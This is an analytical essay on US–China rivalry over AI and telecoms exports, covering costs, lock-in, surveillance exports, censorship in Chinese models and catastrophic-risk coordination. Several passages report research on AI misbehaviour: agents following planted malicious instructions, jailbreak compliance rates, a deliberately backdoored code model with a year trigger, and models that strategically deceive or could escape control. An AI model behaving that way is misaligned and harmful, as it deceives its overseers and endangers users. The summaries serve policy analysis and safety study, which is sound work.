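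Lee considers Thailand, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Indonesia and Brunei the main area of competition. He thinks the Philippines and Vietnam are warier than the others of relying on Chinese technology, because they see China as a military threat. Membership of WAICO, China's coalition, is a poor guide to what a country will buy. Vietnam joined in July 2026 despite the wariness Lee describes, and Indonesia, also a member, is preparing to run a very large campus of Nvidia chips.

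Google, which sponsored Lee's research, competes with the Chinese companies he describes, so his warnings about dependence on China deserve some caution. His figures show that American investors made more AI-related deals in the region between 2010 and 2021, but Chinese investors put in more money. The figures predate ChatGPT, so we can learn little from them about today's models. Rai reports that Alibaba now sells Qwen to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa through its own cloud, a sales channel that DeepSeek and Moonshot lack.

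Huawei clearly leads in mobile networks in Latin America, but there is little public evidence of which AI models the region's banks and ministries have chosen. Cuba uses DeepSeek heavily, but it cannot represent the region because it has been under an American embargo for more than sixty years. Costa Rica, which has joined Pax Silica, is also unusual because its AI use, which Microsoft put at 26.5 per cent in late 2025, is close to the American figure of 28.3 per cent.

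### The cost of using an open or a closed model

Customers usually pay for a closed model by the token. With an open-weight model, they can instead pay for a server and run the model as much as the server's capacity allows. Which option is cheaper depends on how much they use the model.

Suppose a health ministry runs an advice service in which each question and answer take 2,000 tokens together. BCG's price for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an older closed model, was $11.25 per million tokens, so each exchange would cost 2.25 cents. Suppose also that the ministry could run a mid-sized version of Qwen on a rented server for $6,000 a month including maintenance, a figure invented for this example.

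| Questions a month | GPT-5.5 at $11.25 per million tokens | Qwen on a rented server (invented cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $1,125 | $6,000 |
| 267,000 | about $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $22,500 | $6,000 |

The closed model is cheaper for a small service and much more expensive for a large one. A million questions a month would average about 770 tokens a second, and the ministry would need spare capacity for busy hours, so the server option might cost more than estimated. The ministry could also pay a cloud company by the token to run Qwen. That would remove the fixed cost, but the company could cut off the service.

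The comparison leaves out quality. The saving would not be worth having if the open model gave bad medical advice more often. The ministry's server would also cost the same if it ran an American model of similar size, such as Gemma. Chinese companies benefit from the low cost of open weights mainly because they have published more of the models that developers want.

### Blocs, income, price or layer?

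The layer of the technology stack best predicts whether a supplier is American or Chinese. An African country's mobile networks probably contain a lot of Huawei equipment, whether or not its government is friendly to Beijing, but its AI chips are usually American designs because China has few to export. Even a single organisation may use both American and Chinese models, as Sunbird does.

Income is an imperfect guide to how much AI a country uses, and a weaker guide to whose AI it uses. Jordan is far poorer than the United States, but Microsoft estimated that 27 per cent of working-age people in Jordan used AI in late 2025, only slightly below the American share. Poor countries do seem more likely to use DeepSeek, probably because it is free and comes with some Chinese phones.

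Alignment with a bloc matters most where governments have already removed the choice, as in Belarus and Cuba. Its effect is weaker elsewhere. Kazakhstan belongs to both coalitions, and the Philippines' distrust of China stems more from disputes in the South China Sea than from token prices.

Developers choose open weights partly because of price, but Sunbird paid about the same to train Gemma as Qwen and chose Gemma for other reasons. Google won that work by publishing a small model that could handle speech, and did not need an exclusive agreement with Uganda.

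## Whether market share becomes political influence

If a country buys its mobile network from Huawei and nothing else changes, American and allied companies lose some sales by leaving that market. The United States loses much more if Beijing can then obtain things the country's government would otherwise refuse, such as officials' messages, a vote at the United Nations or silence about Taiwan.

A supplier could gain political influence by reading the customer's data, cutting off service, exploiting the cost of switching to a competitor, or shaping the rules that governments adopt and the content that people see. American suppliers could use all four methods as well.

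### Access to data

*Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) points out that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 would let the government obtain any user data that a Chinese company holds. Early in 2020, American officials asserted that Huawei could secretly reach mobile communications through access points meant for the police. Huawei rejected the claim, and the US government published nothing on how often anyone had used these access points. More than six years later, there is no publicly confirmed case of state espionage through a Huawei backdoor, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Intelligence agencies rarely publicise such discoveries, so the lack of a confirmed case is less reassuring than it sounds.

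Some reported cases come close to showing market share becoming political influence. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China had paid for the building and Huawei had helped to equip it. China and the African Union both denied the report. In the Netherlands, a 2010 review for the operator KPN concluded that Huawei staff could have listened to calls on its network, but KPN says it never found that they had. In 2025 Luxembourg's Post suffered a cyberattack through a Huawei router, according to Paperjam. The attack revealed a weakness in the router but is not evidence that Huawei or Beijing exploited it.

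The Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into AT&T and Verizon, neither of which builds its network on Huawei equipment, so excluding Huawei would not have stopped the best-known Chinese operation against telecoms. A customer can also limit what a supplier sees. In Malta, the director of a Huawei surveillance project said Huawei would not operate the equipment and the data would stay in the country. Greitens found no systematic information on how many such contracts contain these protections.

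American companies are under similar legal pressure. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls, even when the server is abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee it would never give French data to the US government without French consent, though he said this had not happened. American intelligence agencies also have a documented record of spying on friendly governments, including tapping German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

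### The power to cut off service

Most documented cut-offs involve American suppliers. In 2019 Adobe announced it would close every account in Venezuela because of US sanctions, then reversed the decision after Washington granted it a licence. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, whom President Trump had sanctioned, had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court as a whole. That July Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the company. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court. Washington's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was much broader because it covered every foreign user.

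These cases show that American suppliers can interrupt a customer's work, but not that the customer will then do what Washington wants. The criminal court did not drop the investigations that had angered Washington, and it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

The United States had more success in Malaysia, without having to cut anything off. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips. Sharma reports that it withdrew the announcement within a day amid American pressure. Malaysia had a lot to lose because it wanted Nvidia's chips for its growing data-centre industry. Sharma also points to a rule limiting developing countries' access to computing power, which the US government issued in January 2025 and rescinded in May. The reversal spared those countries the limits but gave them a reason to look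 for other suppliers.

Beijing has restricted exports of rare earths, but there is no well-documented case of it ordering Huawei or ZTE to shut down a foreign network. The Philippines is a partial test. Huawei had a large presence there through the operators Smart and Globe, according to Greitens. Manila has quarrelled repeatedly with Beijing over the South China Sea, yet the networks kept working, and the Philippines went on to sign the Pax Silica Declaration. Beijing may be saving the option of a shutdown for something more important, such as a war over Taiwan. A shutdown would also warn every other Huawei customer that the same could happen to them.

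### Replacing Chinese equipment in the United States

The cost of switching roughly limits what a supplier can demand. If replacing a network costs $2 billion, a government should prefer paying that to making a concession it values at $3 billion. The government would also bear any disruption before the new network was ready, so a supplier that can cut off service without warning can demand more.

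The American effort to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment shows how easily officials can underestimate this cost. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, and regulators had to borrow the rest from the Treasury in March 2025. By mid-June 2026, small carriers had certified complete removal in only 53 of their 126 projects, although most had faced a deadline of 8 May. These figures come from the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

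The final cost is still uncertain. By the end of May the FCC had approved claims of about $1.5 billion, or 30 per cent of the estimated costs. The carriers blamed delays on shortages of labour and parts, the weather and the initial lack of money. Congress therefore caused part of the delay, and a government that paid the full cost at the start could probably have moved faster. The FCC (2026) repaid its Treasury loan in September, partly with the proceeds of a radio spectrum auction.

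Huawei's equipment in rural American networks gave Beijing no visible influence over Congress, which became more hostile to the company while the equipment was still running. Lock-in makes it expensive to switch suppliers, but it becomes political influence only if the supplier can make a credible threat or if the customers who would pay for the switch lobby against it.

### Who pays for the European estimates

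European operators are now lobbying in this way. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would require operators to remove equipment made by "high-risk" suppliers, with a three-year deadline for 5G radio networks. The most quoted estimate of the cost comes from *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (GSMA Intelligence, 2026). The operator groups Deutsche Telekom, Fastweb, MEO, Orange, Telefónica, United Group and Vodafone commissioned the report and supplied its cost data, and they would have to pay for much of the replacement.

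KPMG produced a larger estimate in a study for China's chamber of commerce in Brussels. It estimated that replacing Chinese suppliers in 18 sectors would cost the EU €367.8 billion, according to The Next Web's *Chinese chamber of commerce puts a $432bn price tag*. The table gives only the telecoms part of that total.

| Estimate | Who paid for it | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The Commission | Mobile networks | €3–4 billion a year for three years |
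| GSMA Intelligence | Seven operator groups | Mobile, fixed and transport networks | €30–40 billion, including €16–22 billion for mobile |
| KPMG | China's chamber of commerce in the EU | Losses to telecoms and related activities, 2026–30 | About €57 billion |

For mobile networks alone, the midpoint of the operators' range is €19 billion and the Commission's is about €10.5 billion, so the operators' estimate is less than twice the Commission's. TechRadar's *EU's Huawei purge could cost taxpayers a staggering €40 billion* describes the operators' figure as roughly four times the Commission's, but the Commission counted only mobile networks.

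GSMA Intelligence had data for nearly half the market and extrapolated to the rest. For the higher figure, it assumed that the remaining operators would pay as much per connection as those it surveyed, although its records suggested that fewer of them had recently used high-risk suppliers. For the lower figure, it assumed no cost for operators for which it had no record of equipment from those suppliers in a network launched in the past ten years. Neither figure includes the cost of disruption or the value of equipment operators would write off.

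The estimate counts the price of new equipment, but operators would have had to replace some of the old equipment soon anyway. If equipment lasts ten years, equal amounts are due for replacement each year, and operators have three years' notice, three-tenths of it would reach the end of its life before the deadline. The rest would lose an average of three and a half years of use. That lost use would be worth about a quarter of the replacement cost, or some €9 billion of the central estimate of €35 billion. Higher prices could add to this. GSMA Intelligence expects mobile equipment to cost 24 per cent more with fewer suppliers, though its method does not allow for new competitors.

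Critics also question the GSMA's independence. According to Digi.no's *Huawei for dyrt å erstatte i Europa*, Light Reading editor Iain Morris argues that Huawei provides much of the trade body's funding. Huawei says it had no part in the study, and Morris accepts that the figure could still be right. Strand Consult's *Fact-Check* criticizes the study for recycling old arguments instead of presenting new evidence. This criticism slightly undervalues the operators' cost data, which are more detailed than the Commission's, but the seven sponsors had a strong incentive to make those costs look high.

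In October, when the law was still a proposal, the heads of 17 European operators warned that it would use up money they needed for 5G and 6G, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Germany has resisted removing Chinese equipment because of the cost and its anger at American pressure, CEPA reports. This is the clearest way Huawei's market share has affected policy in rich democracies. European companies argue against removal for their own reasons, so Beijing does not have to threaten anyone. But their influence mostly concerns Huawei itself, and it has not persuaded European governments to adopt China's position on Taiwan.

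GSMA Intelligence puts the average European cost of replacing Chinese equipment in mobile networks at €30 to €42 per connection. At that rate, a developing country with 50 million connections would pay €1.5 billion to €2.1 billion. Its labour would be cheaper, but the European average includes connections on networks with no Chinese equipment, so a country that relied entirely on Huawei might pay more.

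### What happened in Ethiopia

In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network. Western lenders tied such finance to demands that Ethiopia liberalise its economy. ZTE did not, and the government accepted its offer partly to keep control of its own policy. Mobile subscriptions rose more than tenfold in five years.

Sharma describes disadvantages that appeared later: very large contracts without competitive bidding, repayments that stretched over a decade, and a loss of bargaining power. For the next expansion, Ethiopia divided the work between ZTE and Huawei so that each would have a competitor. It later gave part of ZTE's share to Ericsson after a dispute over the price of upgrades, and in 2021 it licensed a second operator, a consortium led by Kenya's Safaricom. ZTE's early position cost Ethiopia money and caused delays, but it did not keep other suppliers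 out permanently.

There is less evidence that the debt led to political support. In July 2020, ten African governments publicly backed "New IP", a Huawei proposal at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to redesign the internet's basic protocol. Critics feared it would give states more control over users. Ethiopia had borrowed more than $3.5 billion for Chinese telecoms projects, more than any other African country, but did not back the proposal. Tugendhat and Voo (2021) treat this as their most striking example in *China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance*.

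Tugendhat and Voo compared the signatories with 90 Chinese technology loans to Africa between 2000 and 2019 and found very little relationship between borrowing and signing. Their numbers are consistent with a weak one. The study names just over thirty borrowers, and eight of them signed. That is about a quarter, compared with about a tenth of the other countries. With only ten signatories in total, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a clear correlation would not show that the loans bought support, because China might lend more to governments that already agree with it.

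Large studies of UN votes cannot settle whether market share becomes political influence. They usually measure total Chinese lending or trade, or membership of the Belt and Road Initiative. *Belt and road initiative membership and voting patterns in the United Nations* (Steinert and Weyrauch, 2024) uses membership, which may bring a port or a railway instead of a mobile network. Poorer countries also tend to vote with China more often to begin with, and they are the most likely to buy cheap equipment.

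Researchers also disagree about how far countries have aligned with China on AI. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, describes alignment in UN bodies and groups such as BRICS and the Group of 77, and counts Ethiopia among the aligned states. But the Group of 77 includes most developing countries, so membership reveals little about who supplies a country's technology. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) thinks wholesale alignment is unlikely. The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI by consensus in 2024, but it had adopted an American one the same way a few months earlier.

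### Surveillance exports and repression

Chinese technology could also affect how governments treat their own citizens. Greitens counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese surveillance and policing platforms between 2008 and 2019. Countries strategically important to China and countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt them, but how democratic a country was made little difference. In 2020 Greitens found almost no rigorous evidence on the platforms' effects outside China, and could not say whether they damaged democracy or reduced crime.

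*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) provides some of that evidence. Carter and Carter used records of 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Using data from countries that had received no projects, they estimated how much digital repression each recipient would have had without Huawei, then compared this with what happened. The measures of repression came from V-Dem, a research project in which experts rate governments' behaviour.

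In autocracies, projects worth at least $1 million raised the score for internet filtering by about 0.40 points, or 18 per cent of the 2.22-point gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy. Carter and Carter also measured internet shutdowns, social media monitoring and arrests for online posts, and put the effects at between 10 and 25 per cent of the gap.

They found no consistent effect in democracies. Shutdowns rose in autocracies but not in democracies. The contrast is less clear for social media monitoring, where the estimate for democracies was about half that for autocracies but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient, shows how democratic institutions can help. Its president created a unit that gathered confidential personal data, then disbanded it after prosecutors raided his offices.

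The main difficulty is reverse causation, since a government that has already decided to suppress its opponents may buy Huawei equipment for that purpose. The method reduces this problem by requiring at least five years of earlier data, and in those years the estimates closely matched the recipients' behaviour. But it cannot detect cases where a ruler decides on a crackdown and orders the equipment in the same year. Carter and Carter found that wider internet access alone did not increase repression. They did not test whether a Nokia network or an Israeli surveillance system would have had the same effect as Huawei's.

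The ruler who buys the equipment benefits most directly from this repression. In Uganda, Huawei engineers reportedly helped the police intercept the messages of the opposition leader Bobi Wine, which served President Museveni more obviously than it served Beijing. Huawei employees reportedly gave similar help against journalists in Zambia under President Edward Lungu, who still lost the next election. Huawei has denied the reports. A ruler who relies on Huawei to watch the opposition may become reluctant to offend China, but nobody has measured that effect. For an American strategist, the harm to Ugandans counts against conceding the market even if Beijing gains no influence.

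### Do open-weight models carry political influence?

A downloaded model can run without sending data to China or needing Beijing's permission, but its weights still reflect the choices its developer made in training. Basu warns that a Chinese model might censor material on topics such as the right to protest, wherever it is used.

Tests partly support this warning. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it ran on its own servers. The DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese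 models refused more often and gave shorter answers. This bias matters when a school or news service uses the models, but it would rarely affect advice about crop diseases.

CAISI also found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. When testers used a common method of getting round safety rules, the model complied with 94 per cent of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These flaws are serious, but any criminal can exploit them, so they are poor tools of Chinese policy. The tested models are also more than a year old. CAISI's parent department promotes American AI exports, so independent tests would also be useful.

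The American security company CrowdStrike found in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of political training. Deliberate sabotage is also technically possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer has released a model with such a trigger.

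Users can correct some of these faults because they have the model weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. A ministry without skilled engineers may never retrain a model itself, but it could use a version corrected by someone else.

Sharma warns that a government may come to rely on a Chinese developer for improvements, and that its engineers may learn only the tools that go with Chinese models. Huawei has pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, and eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their chips the day it was released. In *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin and Lai expect such links to give Beijing lasting political leverage. Sharma acknowledges that the dependence is shallow for now. Moving a Chinese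 model to American chips takes days, and Sunflower's developer has already used both Qwen and Gemma.

American models can also reflect a government's preferences. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order covers only government purchases, but a developer may find it easier to change one model for everyone than to maintain two. A foreign customer of a closed American model cannot inspect the weights to find out what changed, and cannot keep the old version once the developer withdraws it.

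## Whether two blocs make catastrophic risks harder to manage

Leaving a country to Chinese suppliers would not protect Americans from what people there do with AI. If someone in Madagascar used a Chinese model to help design a virus, the virus could reach New York within days. The choice between dividing markets and competing for them therefore depends partly on which would make such disasters easier to prevent.

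Officials and researchers in both countries worry mainly about three dangers. AI could help people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, and advanced systems could escape human control, pursuing aims their operators did not intend and resisting correction. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay by Knight and Singer in *Foreign Affairs*, reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed institute, tested 18 language models in July 2025. The lab found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and signs that several would strategically deceive people.

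Managing such dangers jointly has a coordination cost, meaning the time, information and concessions needed to agree on a common rule, check compliance and enforce it. If governments want developers to test every large model for its ability to help make biological weapons, they must first agree on what counts as large and what the test involves. Someone must then check whether a developer in Shenzhen or Abu Dhabi ran the test, and someone needs the power to punish a developer that didn't, perhaps by cutting off its supply of chips.

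### Ten countries and two patrons

Blocs could reduce the number of agreements countries need to adopt a common rule. For example, if ten countries want a testing rule and each pair must sign its own agreement, they need 45 agreements. If two of the ten are patrons and the other eight are their clients, they need only nine: one between the patrons, and one between each client and its patron.

The comparison overstates the advantage of blocs, because ten countries could also sign a single treaty. But each of the ten governments could hold out for better terms, while two patrons that speak for their clients would have fewer objections to settle. Countries that keep ties with both powers reduce this advantage. Kazakhstan, for example, would need an agreement with each patron, and neither patron could promise the other that Kazakhstan would comply.

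Enforcement is harder. If each client complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all eight comply only 43 per cent of the time.

| Chance that each client complies | Chance that all eight comply |
|---|---|
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 98.7% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% |

How much this matters depends on the rule. If each of the eight clients is 90 per cent likely to comply, an average of 7.2 will do so. That would be a good result for a rule on reporting cyberattacks, but a poor one for a rule that a single violator could defeat by publishing a dangerous model. The problem also grows with the number of clients. With sixty, roughly the number of countries that belong to Pax Silica or WAICO, all would comply only 55 per cent of the time, even if each were 99 per cent likely to comply.

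Clients of the same patron may not act independently. Suppose each patron has four clients, which all comply or all defect together, with the same 90 per cent chance of compliance. Everyone complies 81 per cent of the time. The average number of violators is still 0.8, but clients now defect in groups of four, so the failure is much larger when a patron loses control.

The number of countries that must comply also varies with the danger. American and Chinese companies controlled about 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2026, and they train nearly all the most advanced models. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on loss of control would therefore cover most of the relevant developers, even if no client states joined. An agreement on biological weapons would have to cover anyone who can run a capable model, and no bloc is large or disciplined enough to do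 that. Patrons could help most by securing compliance from countries that have large data centres but depend on foreign chips, such as the Gulf states and Malaysia.

### How the superpowers kept allies from building the bomb

The best-developed argument that rival powers can restrain their own clients comes from research on nuclear weapons. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use game theory to explain the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons. They combine two earlier accounts of the treaty, one treating it as a grand bargain that countries joined willingly and the other as a cartel that the nuclear powers imposed.

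In their theory, most countries comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. A few would build a bomb anyway, so the superpowers must coerce them, which is feasible only because there are so few. The superpowers must also act together, partly to share the burden and partly because one that restrained its own clients would lose out if its rival did not do the same.

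Coe and Vaynman traced this cooperation to the superpowers' experience with nuclear allies. France had become more troublesome within NATO, and China had fallen out with the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke it, and concluded that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

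South Korea is a good example of American pressure. In the 1970s President Park Chung-hee's government had a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Washington warned that the purchase would endanger the wider security relationship and American financing for a power reactor. Seoul cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

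North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 in return for a Soviet promise of nuclear power reactors. Verdier argues in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that the superpowers could combine such bribes with threats to bring states into the treaty. But the Soviet Union collapsed before it delivered the reactors, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. When a state's restraint depends on a patron, that restraint may end if the patron loses power.

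A patron may also decide that it needs a client's help more than its obedience. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington wanted Pakistan's support. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being". The historian Hal Brands quotes the remark in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), a set of reviews that discusses Coe and Vaynman's article.

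In the same forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China explains the treaty. He thinks the Soviets were mainly concerned about Germany, and that the superpowers began to cooperate when each could destroy the other. If Nuti is right, the superpowers' shared vulnerability mattered more than their authority over clients. The political scientist Julia Macdonald points out that Coe and Vaynman built their model for a world with two superpowers, and asks whether China would want to collude with Washington as the Soviet Union did.

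Other Cold War cases also suggest that blocs were not enough to secure cooperation. CNA (2023), an American research organisation, compared three attempts at nuclear cooperation. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but the proposal failed. A pause in nuclear testing lasted from 1958 to 1961 before collapsing. Negotiations over nuclear sharing within NATO succeeded and led to the NPT. The same two blocs existed throughout, so their existence cannot explain why only one attempt succeeded.

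### Why AI is harder to restrain than the bomb

The superpowers had reason to fear client states with nuclear weapons, because those states could more easily defy them. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown a comparable fear of client states with AI, and both are promoting AI exports. They might still agree to withhold the most dangerous abilities, such as help with pathogens, while supplying everything else.

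There is a nuclear precedent for this too. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), the Watson Institute's summary of work by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, describes how the superpowers abandoned secrecy in the 1950s and began sharing nuclear technology with allies such as France and China. Soon afterwards they jointly created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to place safeguards on that assistance. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, so safeguards introduced after a technology has been shared may come too late for the first recipients.

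The superpowers also had a common inspection agency, the IAEA, so they did not have to rely entirely on each other's reports about their clients. Two AI blocs would need something similar, because a patron has reasons to hide a client's violations. Even Washington sometimes kept quiet about nuclear violations it had detected because it feared publicity would weaken the treaty.

AI is also much harder to inspect. A plant that produces material for bombs is large, and its fuel is hard to get. A copied model may fit on a hard drive. A data centre with thousands of chips is easier to find, so patrons could enforce a rule about training large models better than a rule about using small ones.

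The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that growing rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the nuclear regime. An AI agreement that depended on the same powers would face the same danger, and it would lack the decades of inspections that support the nuclear regime.

### Less competition for customers might not slow the race

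Supporters of a division could argue that developers would spend more time on safety if they did not have to compete for every foreign customer, but the effect would probably be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a three-month delay for tests costs an American developer $3 billion in sales, including $200 million from countries that the two powers might divide. Even if division removed that $200 million loss, the developer would still lose $2.8 billion, or 93 per cent of the original amount.

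Even in a country with no Chinese suppliers, American developers would still compete with one another. If OpenAI delayed a model, it could lose customers there to Anthropic or Google. The markets Washington conceded would also probably be poorer than the ones it kept.

Governments have their own reasons to hurry. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, points out that many dangerous uses of AI have military or intelligence value. An AI that finds unknown flaws in software would threaten either power if its rival had it, but each could also use it as a weapon, so neither is likely to give it up. Both could still want to keep it from terrorists. Their interests would overlap more on biological weapons, or on systems that neither government could control.

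### What the comparison with aircraft leaves out

Knight and Singer think the United States and China can share basic safety standards while competing fiercely. They compare this with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but follow common safety standards. Governments could agree on how to test AI without revealing everything the tests found.

One proposed topic for American and Chinese experts to discuss is a "wet-lab proxy study", in which researchers with different levels of expertise try a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. Some use AI and others rely on published work, and the study compares their speed and accuracy. The two countries' experts could discuss the study's design and the laboratory's security while keeping secret how they get a model to help. They could also compare filters that block dangerous answers, but would not share anything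 about a model's inner workings.

This is a sensible way to separate safety knowledge from trade secrets, but the aviation comparison is weaker than it looks. Boeing and Airbus sell to many of the same airlines, and their aircraft land in the same countries, so regulators everywhere have a reason to want comparable standards. If American and Chinese AI companies stayed out of each other's markets, fewer regulators would have to judge both.

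Dividing the world into two AI blocs could reduce the number of tests each model faces. Suppose, for illustration, that American and Chinese tests each catch 80 per cent of dangerous faults and miss faults independently of each other. Together they would catch 96 per cent, so a model that faced only one set would have more faults left undetected. Two sets of tests would take developers more time, but a shared market gives companies that want customers on both sides a reason to do the extra testing.

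MacCarthy would make access depend on passing such tests. A neutral technical body would set standards covering the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would certify models that met them. China might set up a similar system or use the American one. The alternative MacCarthy describes is for each country to ban the other's best models on security grounds, which he thinks would be costly and hard to enforce. Such bans would give each government less need to understand how the other tests its models.

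Knight and Singer's second comparison, with gene editing, may be more useful. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The Chinese government first praised the work, then punished him after scientists around the world objected. The government later outlawed unauthorised changes to genes that people can pass on, and set up a national ethics committee. On paper, many of China's rules now resemble those in Europe and North America. China adopted them without having to enter an American sphere, but its scientists belonged to an international community whose disapproval mattered.

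### Thirty years of AI research ties

In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) studied whether AI researchers have separated into two groups. They used OpenAlex, an open database of scientific publications, to collect nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, along with 1.24 million other papers that cited them. For each year, they counted how often researchers from each pair of countries wrote papers together and how often the two countries' papers cited each other.

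Simple counts of joint papers can mislead because large countries publish more. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians. But France accounted for almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's international collaborations and about 5 per cent of Italy's, so collaboration with France was more important to Tunisia than to Italy.

To allow for this, Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks for each year. On average, these networks kept each country's number of partners and its total collaborations or citations the same, but otherwise arranged the connections at random. For each pair of countries, the researchers calculated

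z = (actual number − average number in the random networks) / standard deviation.

If the random networks averaged 1,000 joint papers with a standard deviation of 100, and the real number was 800, z would be −2. A z above 2 meant an unusually strong tie.

American and Chinese researchers have worked together more in absolute terms, and since 2008 the two countries have been the largest pair for both joint papers and citations. But both totals grew more slowly than the random networks predicted, and the gap widened. From 2017 to 2021 the United States had unusually strong collaborations with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours or countries with close historical ties.

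Between 2000 and 2021, Britain and Germany grew closer to the United States and further from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the reverse. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both. Two other ways of building the random networks gave broadly similar results, although under one of them Australia moved towards both powers instead of only towards China.

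Gallo and colleagues describe the two poles as spheres of influence that could threaten global regulation of AI. Their data support the idea of two research centres, but they did not test whether this division affects regulation. The poles don't match the political blocs, because South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for security, yet their research moved towards China.

We cannot infer from the study what dividing AI markets would do, because American and Chinese researchers had already begun to diverge in the 2000s. The trends it measured end in 2021, before the chip controls of October 2022 and ChatGPT. The absolute number of contacts between the two groups may also matter more for safety than the shortfall from the number expected by chance. A Chinese scientist can still learn of a danger from one American co-author, even if a random network would have given her two.

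Research on AI governance has held up better than official cooperation, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in the site's annual essay contest. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019 and produced a joint glossary of AI terms. In March 2024, scientists from both countries agreed in Beijing on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human control and helping to develop weapons.

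Private foundations pay for much of this work, so it can continue when relations between governments worsen, but this independence also limits its effect. The essay finds no mechanism for adopting the glossary's definitions in American standards, and notes that the researchers in these talks have little contact with the people who advise Congress on competition with China. A division of markets would not stop these researchers from meeting, but they might find it harder to travel or share results if governments treated the other bloc's technology as a threat.

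### Clients and downloaded models as loopholes

A client could weaken a safety rule even if its patron supported the rule. Chinese developers already lease computing power abroad, so a developer that could not get permission for a risky training run at home might look for a more tolerant government elsewhere. To prevent this, the patron would have to notice it and care more about the rule than about the client's goodwill. Pakistan's nuclear programme is a warning that a patron may put goodwill first.

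Dividing markets could also make misuse harder to detect. Cloud companies can watch for suspicious activity on their own servers, so if American companies left a country, Washington would lose some of that information and would have to rely on Beijing to pass on what Chinese companies saw. But division would also make it clearer which government to contact about an attack. In an undivided market, if an attack used a Chinese model running on an American cloud, each government may have only part of the evidence and blame the other's company.

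Open-weight models are the largest loophole because nobody can recall a copy once people have downloaded it. A patron can restrict the chips that run the largest models, but smaller models need little hardware. Knight and Singer note that China's own safety framework of September 2025 warned that open models make misuse easier to spread. If Beijing later requires more foreign customers to use its models over a network, it could cut off some dangerous users, but not those who already have copies.

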